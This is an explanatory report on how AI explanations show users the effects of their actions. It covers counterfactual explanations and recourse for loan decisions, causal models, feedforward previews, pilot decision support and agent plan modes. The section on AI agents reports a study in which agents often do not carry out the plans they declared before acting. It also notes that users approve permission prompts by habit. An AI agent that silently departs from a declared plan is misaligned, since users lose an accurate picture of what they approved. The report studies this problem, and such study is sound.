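# Explanations that show users how their actions change what an AI system does next

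## What these explanations tell a user, and the ideas they rest on

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Some explanations account for something a system has already done. Others describe what the system will probably do next, what it would do if the user acted differently, or what would have to change for it to give a different answer.

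*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application the bank's model rejects. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what would change the decision. Once she has a plan, such as getting a better-paid job and reapplying next year, she will also want to know what will happen if she carries it out.

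The bank can give its reasons as reason codes, a short list of the factors that most affected the decision, such as "low account balance". These explain the past decision but leave out how much higher the balance has to be. If the applicant asks what would change the decision, the bank can give a counterfactual explanation, which states how an input would have to differ for the system to give a different output. For example, the model would have approved the loan with $5,000 more in the account. If the bank also advises the applicant on how to get a different decision, it is offering algorithmic recourse.

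*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealized. People who explain models usually fix the "then" (here, approval) and search for an "if" that produces it. Researchers in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, fix the "if" and estimate the "then". The applicant needs both to plan for next year, and methods for one don't necessarily work for the other.

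The phrase "would have approved" describes a decision the bank has already made, but the applicant will read it as a promise about the next one. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that moving from one to the other commonly relies on the assumption that the world is stationary, so that what would have worked then will work now. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, distinguishes reasoning about what may happen from reasoning about how the past might have gone, and reports that nearly all analyses of causal explanation dealt with the past.

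### Four things an action can change

"What happens if I do this?" has no single answer until somebody settles what "this" changes.

| What the action changes | What stays as it was | Who typically asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input to a fixed model | The model and the world | A professional decision maker | A loan officer types a higher balance into the form |
| The world the model describes | The model | A decision subject, the person the decision is about | The applicant earns more and applies again |
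| The state an agent responds to | The agent's rule for acting | An operator | A warehouse supervisor shuts a door in a robot's path |
| The model itself | Possibly nothing | A user of a personalised service | A listener presses "dislike" and later recommendations shift |

The pairing with users is rough, since a doctor who tries out inputs on a screen will eventually prescribe something to a real patient, but it reflects a difference in what people ask. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) sorted 222 papers by the questions those papers attribute to users. The question "What would the system do if I did Y?" comes from work on systems that keep a profile of the user. People who repair a faulty system ask how a change affects the rest of it. As Eiband and colleagues acknowledge, researchers did not always get these questions from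 actual users, so the collection is better evidence of what designers expect than of what users want.

**Inputs.** A model, in the loan case, is a function that takes recorded facts about a person and returns an output. Each recorded fact is a feature. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give their example bank a model with two features, which approves a loan when

salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000.

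An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is too low for approval. The model approves the application if a loan officer changes the balance field to $30,000 or the salary field to $100,000. The officer can try both in a few seconds, and both results are true of the model, but editing a field doesn't change the applicant's actual finances.

The customer has to change her real account, which is an intervention rather than a prediction. A prediction uses one fact to guess another, while an intervention sets a variable to a new value and may also change other variables that depend on it. It is reasonable to predict from a healthy balance that a customer will repay. But keeping borrowed money in the account for a week would satisfy the bank's formula without necessarily making her any more likely to repay. Shmueli and colleagues make the general point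 that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which are not guaranteed to match the processes at work in reality.

Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes the difference as a ladder of three questions, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The question on the bottom rung is how seeing X would change one's belief about Y. The next is how acting on X would change Y, and the top one is what Y would have been had one acted on X. More data will not make it possible to answer the two higher questions, because for any table of two correlated variables, however long, a statistician can build one model in which X produces Y and another in which Y produces X, and both will fit equally well.

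A structural causal model breaks the tie by assumption. It is a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved factors. In the loan example, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500 and her balance is $25,000, so her own U must be $2,500. Now raise her salary to $85,000 and leave U alone. Her balance becomes $28,000, her score comes to exactly $225,000, and she gets the loan. From the bank's formula alone she would have concluded that she needed a raise of $25,000. With the savings equation, $10,000 is enough. The equation only runs one way, though. A gift of $5,000 would also get her the loan, but it would do nothing for her salary; to model the gift, one strikes out the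 equation for the balance and writes in the new figure.

Advice can also fail because of the downstream effects of following it. In a second example from the same paper, a farming team gets a counterfactual explanation that favours a higher rice paddy. But moving uphill cools the paddy by about a degree Celsius per 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not improve.

The weakest part is the 0.3. Estimating a savings equation from observational data requires first assuming which variables affect which, and an applicant may not save like the average customer. Savings also take time to build up after a raise. One of Beretta's main criticisms of existing recourse methods is that they neglect time. This is fair, because advice that works after three years of saving is of limited use to someone who wants the house now.

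An agent, such as a warehouse robot, makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. The **state** is the part of the situation that matters for the choice, such as where the robot is, how much charge it has and which doors are open. An **action** is one of the moves available to it. The **policy** is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "take the shortest open route, but go to the charger when the battery falls below 20 percent". If a supervisor shuts a door, the policy stays the same and the robot takes a longer route. The detour drains the battery to 19 percent, so the robot heads for the charger with the parcel still on board. Someone who predicted only the robot's next turn would not have foreseen this interruption to the delivery.

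Predicting several steps ahead requires a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Chaining its predictions gives a possible future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting which futures are plausible under different actions from replaying the same world with only one decision changed. The second is much more demanding. Suppose one simulated run has a door open and another has it shut. If a forklift happens to block the aisle only in the run with the door shut, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the door, however realistic each run looks.

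On a personalised service, a user's action can change the system that responds next time. A listener who presses "dislike" does this deliberately. It can also happen unintentionally through a performative effect, in which people act on a model's outputs or explanations, their behaviour changes the data, and the data later change the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) depicts this as a cycle in which the deployed model alters its environment, the altered environment produces new data, and the model is retrained.

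Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the cycle at a bank. Customers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make them more likely to default. Other customers change their payment patterns to get a better prediction, and the correlations the model learned stop holding. In that literature, D(θ) denotes the distribution of the data that a model with parameters θ receives once it is in use. Standard training assumes that this distribution does not depend on θ.

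So the mortgage applicant does not fit in only one row of the table. One person who follows the bank's advice changes her own finances. If thousands follow it, a $30,000 balance may no longer separate good borrowers from bad, and the bank may retrain its model. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues count algorithmic recourse as a form of performative prediction. Their clearest example is a navigation app that recommends a side road after a concert. Its forecast that the road will be quick is correct until so many drivers follow the recommendation that the road jams.

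### When explanation is needed, and how to judge it

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treat interpretability as a system's capacity to give people explanations or other information that they can understand. They do not think every system needs it. For example, software that sorts letters by postal code can do without it, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the software works.

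They argue that explanations are needed when the problem's formulation is incomplete, meaning that its designers could not write down everything that matters in a form a computer can optimise or a tester can check. For example, a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Nor can anyone list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what the formulation left out.

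Incompleteness differs from measurable uncertainty. Engineers can put a margin of error on an estimate of a missile's position and take that margin into account. Similarly, the applicant can take uncertainty into account if the bank tells her that she has a 70 percent chance of approval next year. But if whoever calculated that figure never considered that the bank might replace its model before then, no margin of error around it covers the omission.

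This argument suits the bank better than the applicant. If the bank has validated its model for years and has good grounds to trust it, the postal-code reasoning weakens the case for an explanation, but the applicant still has no mortgage and doesn't know what to do about it. A defender could reply that the problem was incomplete all along because the bank's objective leaves out her interests. That may be true, but then almost every decision about a person is incomplete, and the test no longer identifies which cases need explaining.

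In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose judging an explanation by the actions it enables. They drew on 11 earlier publications to compile ten categories of information that explanations contain, and listed the actions each category could support. These actions may be mental, such as deciding whether to keep using a system, performed on the interface, or taken outside it, such as asking a colleague for help. The literature contained too few of the last two kinds, with only seven distinct interface actions and six external ones.

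Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock screens for choosing a drug dose or placing a student in a computer science course. The interviews yielded 60 actions and 12 categories of information. One category covers how different inputs, such as changed test scores, would lead to different results, and ten of the fourteen participants wanted this information so they could know the possible outcomes. The screens did not respond to clicks, so the study records what participants expected to do with such information, but not whether they would do it.

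Mental actions dominated the interviews: Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 of them, against 200 on the interface and 270 outside it. That is a problem for the proposal as well as a finding. One doctor, asked what action would follow from seeing the model's variables, answered that it would be to trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." If more trust counts as a successful action, an explanation can pass the test by making people trust a bad model. An action-based standard therefore needs a second condition, that the promised result actually comes about. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already named the property. They call it causality, and it holds when the change in output that a model predicts also occurs in the real system. (Their scheme for testing explanations, which ranges from real tasks with real users to measures with no people at all, is a separate contribution.)

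Interface designers had meanwhile arrived at a similar demand in a different way. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 design recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers, and condensed them into 18 guidelines. Under Guideline 16, "Convey the consequences of user actions", a product should update at once or "convey how user actions will impact future behaviors of the AI system". Microsoft's page on the guideline, *Convey the consequences of user actions*, lists design patterns for applying it. It gives the example of a photo app that, when a user starts to tag a person, shows how the tag will affect other photos.

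To see whether the guidelines applied to real products, Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for examples in 20 of them. One found a music service where pressing "like" or "dislike" brought up a message that more or fewer such songs would follow. Another wrote of a social network that you can unfollow or like things, but "how that affects you isn't clear. It just sorta happens." The exercise showed that practitioners can recognise when a product follows or breaks the guideline, but it did not measure whether users do better when a product follows it. The guideline may be hardest to follow where it matters most, because under guideline 13, the same products should also learn from user behaviour. Amershi and colleagues expect the two guidelines to conflict when the model is complex, since a system that learns from everything a person does has many consequences to convey.

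## Previewing what the system will do before the user commits

Guideline 16 does not specify when a product should convey the consequences of a user's action, and Microsoft has a separate design pattern for each moment. In *Pattern 16A*, the product describes or shows the consequences before the user acts, which is called feedforward. In *Pattern 16B*, the product gives this information just after the action or makes the change immediately. In *Pattern 16C*, the product later reminds the user of something they did and offers to undo it.

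Whether to explain an action's effects before or after the user takes it depends mainly on the stakes and on how easily the user can undo it. A listener who presses "dislike" by mistake can take it back, so a message afterwards is enough. Someone about to let an assistant email 400 customers needs to see the email first. Reminders suit old choices that still have effects. For example, a listener who blocked a singer three years ago may wonder why the singer never comes up. Microsoft suggests giving the reminder when the user does something that the old choice affects, such as searching for the singer, and warns that asking users to reconfirm too often is disruptive.

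The message should make clear how far the action's effects reach. Marking an email as spam, for example, might only move that message, or it might also train the filter that everyone else uses. Microsoft also advises matching the interruption to the severity of the consequences, with a dialogue box that blocks the user from continuing for severe ones and a small indicator for minor ones.

These criteria work well for deliberate actions, but the patterns also apply to implicit feedback, which a system gathers from ordinary use, such as how much of a video someone watches. A warning before every video would be impractical. Microsoft's *Pattern 16D* (2021) covers such cases with help pages. It recommends that these pages give priority to implicit feedback, but acknowledges that some users might not read them. People are therefore less likely to see an explanation of implicit feedback than of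 deliberate actions, even though they are also less likely to notice its influence.

### A description or a simulated preview

Pattern 16A allows the preview to be either a description or a simulation. A description can express a condition or a doubt, such as "this will probably remove most live recordings". A simulation shows the playlist without those songs, so the user doesn't have to imagine it. But a simulation takes longer to produce, and the system has to fill in details it may not know.

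*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated previews with 24 people who wore augmented reality headsets while they painted digitally, played a game and mixed cocktails. The previews forecast how the user's own next step would affect the task, not what an AI system would decide. For example, if a painter adds a sun to the background layer, the picture looks fine, but moving the sun later will mean repainting the sky. Foresee shows a short explanation and an image of that problem before the painter chooses a layer.

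The first version of the interface gave participants written instructions, reference images and cues overlaid on their surroundings. The second added a generated video of the next action, and the full version also showed the consequences of mistakes, comparisons of methods and a preview of later steps. Each participant used each version on a different task, so only eight people used any given version on the same task.

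Across the three tasks combined, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in performance or in scores on a quiz afterwards. In painting, participants completed 82.7 percent of steps without a recorded error with the full previews, 62.5 percent with the video version and 47.1 percent with basic guidance. Only the difference between the full and basic versions was significant. Painters with the full version also scored higher on the quiz than those with the video version (75.2 against 54.2 percent), but this difference was not significant after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. Average workload ratings in painting were lower with full previews than with basic guidance (44.9 against 62.6), but not significantly.

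The experiment gives some reason to doubt that video helps by itself. Participants skipped the video in about three quarters of the game's steps. One participant who saw an image of a consequence could not connect it to their own problem and wanted to know which value or selection to change. Every version included both text and images, so the experiment did not compare the two.

### From button labels to predicted paths

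According to *Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution* (Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues, 2013), the term feedforward entered interface design in 2002. The paper distinguishes feedforward from two better-known ideas, perceived affordance and feedback. A button's shape is a perceived affordance because it suggests that users can press it. The label "Delete" is feedforward because it shows users what pressing the button will do. The message "3 files deleted" is feedback. Feedback can also become feedforward for the next action, as when a lit lamp indicates that flicking the switch again will turn it off.

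Vermeulen and colleagues also describe two ways feedforward goes wrong. It is hidden when a button has no label and false when the label is incorrect. Malicious software often uses false labels to trick users. In a conventional program, the designer knows what the button does, so a false label is either a mistake or a lie. The designer of a system that learns, or of an agent that plans its own steps, often does not know exactly what will follow, so the label is a forecast that can be wrong even if nobody was careless.

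Engineers who design controls for vehicles have long worked with forecasts. A large ship responds so slowly to its rudder that a helmsman who waits to see the effect of a turn may oversteer. A predictor display draws the vehicle's future path, extrapolated from its present motion and the position of its controls. Many drivers know a simple version from the guide lines on a reversing camera. At low speed, a car with its front wheels held at an angle δ follows a circle of radius

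R = L / tan δ,

where L is the distance between the axles. If L is 2.7 metres and δ is 20 degrees, R is about 7.4 metres, and the display lays that arc over the camera picture. When the driver turns the wheel, the arc bends before the car has moved.

The forecast assumes that the driver will hold the wheel still and that the tyres will not slip. Its errors also grow with distance. After s metres, a car with turning radius R has moved sideways by roughly s²/2R. If a faulty steering sensor puts the line 5 centimetres off after two metres, the line will therefore be about 20 centimetres off after four, though it looks equally sharp at both distances.

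Human factors researchers study how people work with machines. They divide situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Models of agent transparency use the same levels to specify what an agent's display should show. For the warehouse robot behind its shut door, the first level covers its position and battery charge, the second covers its reason for taking the long route, and the third covers its upcoming stop at the charger. A supervisor deciding whether to reopen the door needs the projection, preferably with an indication of how certain it is.

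### Projecting the options instead of recommending one

Most decision-support systems produce a complete answer and then explain it. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) call these backward reasoning designs in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*. They argue that explanations may not adequately address uncertain outputs, and that designers should also consider forward reasoning designs, in which users take an active part in the task. A system can support forward reasoning by projecting the consequences of the options a user is considering, without picking one.

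Pilots who cannot land where they planned must choose another airport. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, found that pilots seemed to prefer unobtrusive help to a system that ranks the options when they have to decide.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with an experiment on 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320. Every pilot had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, showing the time to reach each one and the fuel that would remain. The baseline version offered only this table. The "continuous support" version also marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, even during normal flight, so that pilots could prepare a plan before anything went wrong. The recommendation version suggested up to three airports, but only in an emergency. A combined version offered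 continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Eight pilots used each version, and all of them went through the same three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg, the destination, about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for traffic from other Hamburg flights diverting there. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering that traffic.

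| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved against the baseline after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | n/a |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation group wrongly chose Hanover significantly more often than the baseline group. The estimated sixfold increase in risk is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 39. In the second scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Many had already settled on Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. The 82-second difference, like the 85 seconds in the table, is significant only at a lenient 10 percent level. When Hamburg closed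 and the decision was not urgent, decision times did not differ.

Continuous support therefore looks somewhat safer than recommendations, and no slower. But all four groups saw the projected times and fuel, so the experiment does not show what the projections contributed. They may have contributed a lot, since 30 of the 32 pilots said in interviews that the main benefit was the quick overview of information, and the baseline table already provided much of that. The pilots who had only the table were also the least likely to overlook the traffic. Zhang and colleagues did not measure workload, so it is unclear whether these pilots had to work harder to achieve this.

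### What AI agents show before they act

An AI agent that edits files or sends messages can present a plan before it starts, or ask permission for individual actions along the way. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a plan mode that Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built for an agent in the spreadsheet program Excel. When someone asks for a household budget, the agent first asks about details such as the time period and sources of income. It then lists up to seven one-sentence steps, including any assumptions it made about unanswered questions. The user can edit the steps or run only the first few, and the agent cannot change the workbook until the user presses a button. Kumar and colleagues deliberately kept technical details out of the plan, so the user previews the design of the budget but not the finished sheet.

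Permission prompts usually show the exact command but not what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper counts such uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses. To show which files will change, the software would have to run the command on a copy of the files or predict the result, for example with a world model.

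A plan is a good preview only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that wrote plans and then worked through tasks one action at a time. An agent counted as following its plan if it completed the steps in order, even if it took extra actions in between. On three sets of tasks, covering web browsing, software repair and simulated household chores, agents followed their plans in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On a fourth set, also web browsing, the range was 42 to 68 percent.

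Agents deviated from longer plans more often. On one of the browsing sets, the model Qwen3.6-35B followed 62 percent of its shortest plans, 18 percent of those with six or seven steps, and 4 percent of those with more than ten. This pattern would be expected if each step adds another chance to deviate. For example, an agent that follows each step 90 percent of the time will complete a ten-step plan as written about 35 percent of the time.

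The test is strict, since missing one step counts as a failure even though an agent that meets an obstacle often should change course. The models tested were also smaller or faster, not the strongest of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to leading agents. But a user who approves a ten-step plan may reasonably think they have approved those ten steps.

Developers can reduce the gap by building the plan into the software that runs the agent. When Oota and colleagues did this, success on the household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent, and on software repair from 36 to 44 percent. But Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a subpar plan hurt performance more than no plan. So the user has to judge whether the plan is good as well as whether it matches their request. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that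 people often felt trapped once an agent had begun a poor approach, and recommends letting them edit the plan beforehand and pause or roll back the work later.

### Precise, uncertain and outdated forecasts

A preview can mislead by looking more exact than it is. In the pilots' experiment, the system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a sensible alternative to Hanover. Many pilots thought the runways were fine but still found the colour hard to ignore, and one looked at Hanover for that reason. A fixed threshold had made a minor reservation look like a warning. Generated pictures carry a similar risk, because an image model has to draw something definite. Sun and colleagues note that it can produce a plausible picture of a step that would not work.

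The figures in a preview may also rest on assumptions that the user cannot see. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wondered what the system took into account. They asked whether the flying time included the approach to the airport and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. An error margin around the fuel figure would not show whether the reserve was included. A pilot who guesses wrongly could think there is fuel to spare when only the reserve is left.

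A preview that was right when the system made it can also go out of date. Foresee generated previews of later steps from the current screen instead of predicting how the screen would look by then, so a preview of step six could show the canvas as it was at step two. The median video took about 10 seconds to process, but one in twenty took more than a minute. If the user moved on before a video was ready, Foresee could not cancel the job or deal with the outdated result.

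The pilots' own preparations also became outdated. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, but they then needed a suitable airport near their destination. Recalculating the times and fuel would have fixed the first problem but not the second, because the pilots had prepared for the wrong kind of event.

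### Reading the preview or approving by habit

A preview helps only if the user reads it before approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

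Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the decline over a session counts against any design that relies on frequent confirmation.

Users may respond to frequent approval prompts by letting the agent act without asking. They had done so in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. An agent that learned from those approvals to ask less often could therefore be mistaking fatigue or pressure for trust.

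Plans seem to get more attention, though the evidence that people read them closely is mixed. Kumar and colleagues had 24 spreadsheet users complete one task with plan mode and another without it. Ten changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. On average, each person stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and only 0.7 after seeing a plan. With plan mode, they needed fewer turns for corrections afterwards (1.4 against 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 against 8.8 minutes), and the finished workbooks were similar. Most people preferred plan mode, but the questions may have helped them more than the preview did.

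Users who look at a preview can also misread it. In early tests of *Plover* (2026), an agent that operates other programs through their on-screen interfaces, one of six participants mistook a proposed plan for additions to the current plan.

One response is to preview only the actions that need it. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) did not want an agent to interrupt them while it searched their files, but nearly all were dissatisfied when it sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper places the preview after the agent has prepared something and before it carries it out, and suggests standing rules such as "always ask before sending emails". *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Both ideas apply Microsoft's criterion of reversibility to single actions, so the software must be able to predict what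 an action will do. Sending an email is easy to classify, but running "python3 setup.py" could be harmless or irreversible, depending on the script's contents.

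## Computing which change would alter a decision

A preview helps people who already have an action in mind. An applicant a bank has just turned down often has none, so the software has to find one for her.

Suppose the bank's formula, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, is

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4,

and the bank approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. She could gain the missing point by earning 20 more, by saving 10 more, or by combining smaller changes. Before a computer can choose between these, somebody has to fix the desired outcome, list what she can change and set a cost for each change. The program then searches for a cheap change that works. Afterwards somebody has to check that the result is plausible and decide how many alternatives to show her.

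### Fixing the outcome and listing the changes

Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so approval isn't the only outcome an explanation could target. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a careful borrower who only wants a loan at a low rate. Advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may be useless to her, and she may not realise that she could have asked about a cheaper one. A lender could also pick the rate that earns it the most and explain how to qualify for that.

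The next step is to list what can change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) excludes features that nobody can alter, such as age. It also excludes marital status, which people can change but a lender shouldn't expect them to. Other features can change in only one direction, since a person can earn a doctorate but not lose it. The amounts must also be possible, so someone with five credit cards can go down to three but not to half a card.

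A change is actionable if the particular person can make it without more hardship than they can bear. A general list like this one removes only the changes that nobody can or should make.

Even so, the list can determine whether there is any advice to give. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of linear models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. The models predicted defaults about equally well, but only some of them left every rejected customer a way to be approved. In the others, the obstacle was a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted, which no later action can undo. A developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

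### Searching for the nearest accepted input

Many later methods build on the search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They leave the model as it is and look for an altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's real record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record x′, and y′ is the output she wants, which is zero in the loan example. The first term is the squared gap between f(x′) and y′. The second, d, measures how far the altered record is from the real one. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

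To add up changes in different units, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over the features k.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. Suppose the MAD is 15 for income and 5 for savings. Earning 20 more then counts as a distance of 20/15, or 1.33, and saving 10 more counts as 10/5, or 2. The search recommends the higher income because its distance is smaller.

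With λ set to 1, the best compromise is to raise income by only 6.7, which leaves the applicant two thirds of a point short. The increase is 18.7 with λ at 10 and 19.9 with λ at 100. The program therefore keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance also affects how many features change. Minimising the sum of absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the advice easier to state. If the program instead minimised the sum of squared changes, without scaling them, the advice would be for the applicant to raise her income by 4 and her savings by 8.

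Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, only the exam scores changed, except that race also changed to white for both Black students in the example.

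That last result is useless as advice but valuable to an auditor, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of many changes that would lead to another outcome. Barocas and colleagues add that a method designed to find the easiest change could hide the fact that a decision depended mainly on something the person cannot change.

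The impossible grade averages show why the result needs a plausibility check. Wachter and colleagues compare their search to adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker alters an image so slightly that people barely notice, but a classifier gives it a different label. The altered image is very close to the original but does not resemble anything in the real world. Designers can cap each feature at the range seen in the training data, but a capped value can still be meaningless, such as a value for race halfway between the two in the data, and values that are ordinary on their own can form an impossible combination. A stricter check accepts only results that resemble many real records. This makes it more likely that somebody could have the recommended profile, but it does not show that this applicant could acquire it.

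### Proving that nothing will work

If a search of this kind finds no acceptable change, it may simply have started in the wrong place. Ustun and colleagues wanted to be able to tell a rejected applicant that no route exists, so they limited themselves to linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their problem is

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

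where a is a list of changes, +1 stands for approval, and A(x) contains the changes that the list permits for someone with record x.

They solve it as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables can only take whole values. Each feature has a grid of permitted changes, and each change has a yes-or-no variable. The solver can choose at most one change per feature, and together the changes must raise the score to the threshold. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second either to find the easiest combination or to prove that none existed. If the loan applicant can earn at most 10 more and save at most 4 more, the proof is easy to check by hand, because she can gain at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 points, which is not enough to reach the threshold.

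A proof that no change would alter a decision depends on the limits someone set on the possible changes. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, because overly strict ones can make a model appear to block people when it does not. They also note that a proof about a linear model does not carry over to a complex model that the linear one approximates. The approximation may help find a change that works, but it cannot show that no such change exists.

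They measure the difficulty of a change in percentiles, so moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income counts as a shift of 20. For advice to individuals, they use a version that treats changes near the top as harder. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people still ahead, from 10 to 5 percent, whereas moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50 to 45 percent.

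This allowed them to audit whole models as well as advise individuals. In one test, they trained a model without the records of anyone under 35 and applied it to everyone. To be approved, the typical young adult rejected by this model had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. Both models approved the same share of people, so comparing approval rates would not have revealed the problem.

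The same experiment also produced bad advice. One of the changes it listed for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model had learned a weight that counted this change in the customer's favour. The solver worked correctly, and only someone who knows what a late payment is would notice the problem.

### Offering several routes

The cheapest route on paper may be closed to a particular person, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. They start the search from different random points and keep the different answers. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, found that random starts often lead to the same place. Their own method, known by the name of its software, DiCE, searches for k examples c₁ to cₖ together. It minimises

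(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first term penalises examples that do not get the desired decision. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero once the example is safely past the threshold. A squared gap would keep pushing an already approved example towards a probability of 100 percent, making the changes needlessly large. The second term keeps the examples close to the real person.

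The third term rewards variety. K is a table that gives each pair of examples a similarity of 1/(1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 when the examples are identical, because their similarity is 1. It rises to 0.75 at a distance of 1, where the similarity is 0.5, and to 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving the examples even further apart adds little.

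Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets, covering income, two kinds of credit decision and bail. Nearly all its examples changed the model's decision, even when they asked for ten at a time. On the bail data, most of the ten examples from the next best method were duplicates or failed to change the decision. Because DiCE's examples were more varied, they also differed more from the original person.

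DiCE's examples may also be no use to the person they are meant for. One of the models predicted whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education, one example was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. Users can prevent some of this by holding features fixed, limiting their ranges or giving them different weights. Otherwise, diversity only increases the chance that one of the examples will suit them.

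### Accepted, likely to be accepted, or qualified

All the methods so far change features independently, so they miss how changing one feature can change others, as in the earlier bank and rice paddy examples. Karimi and colleagues instead propose causal recourse, which looks for the intervention that leads to approval with the least effort.

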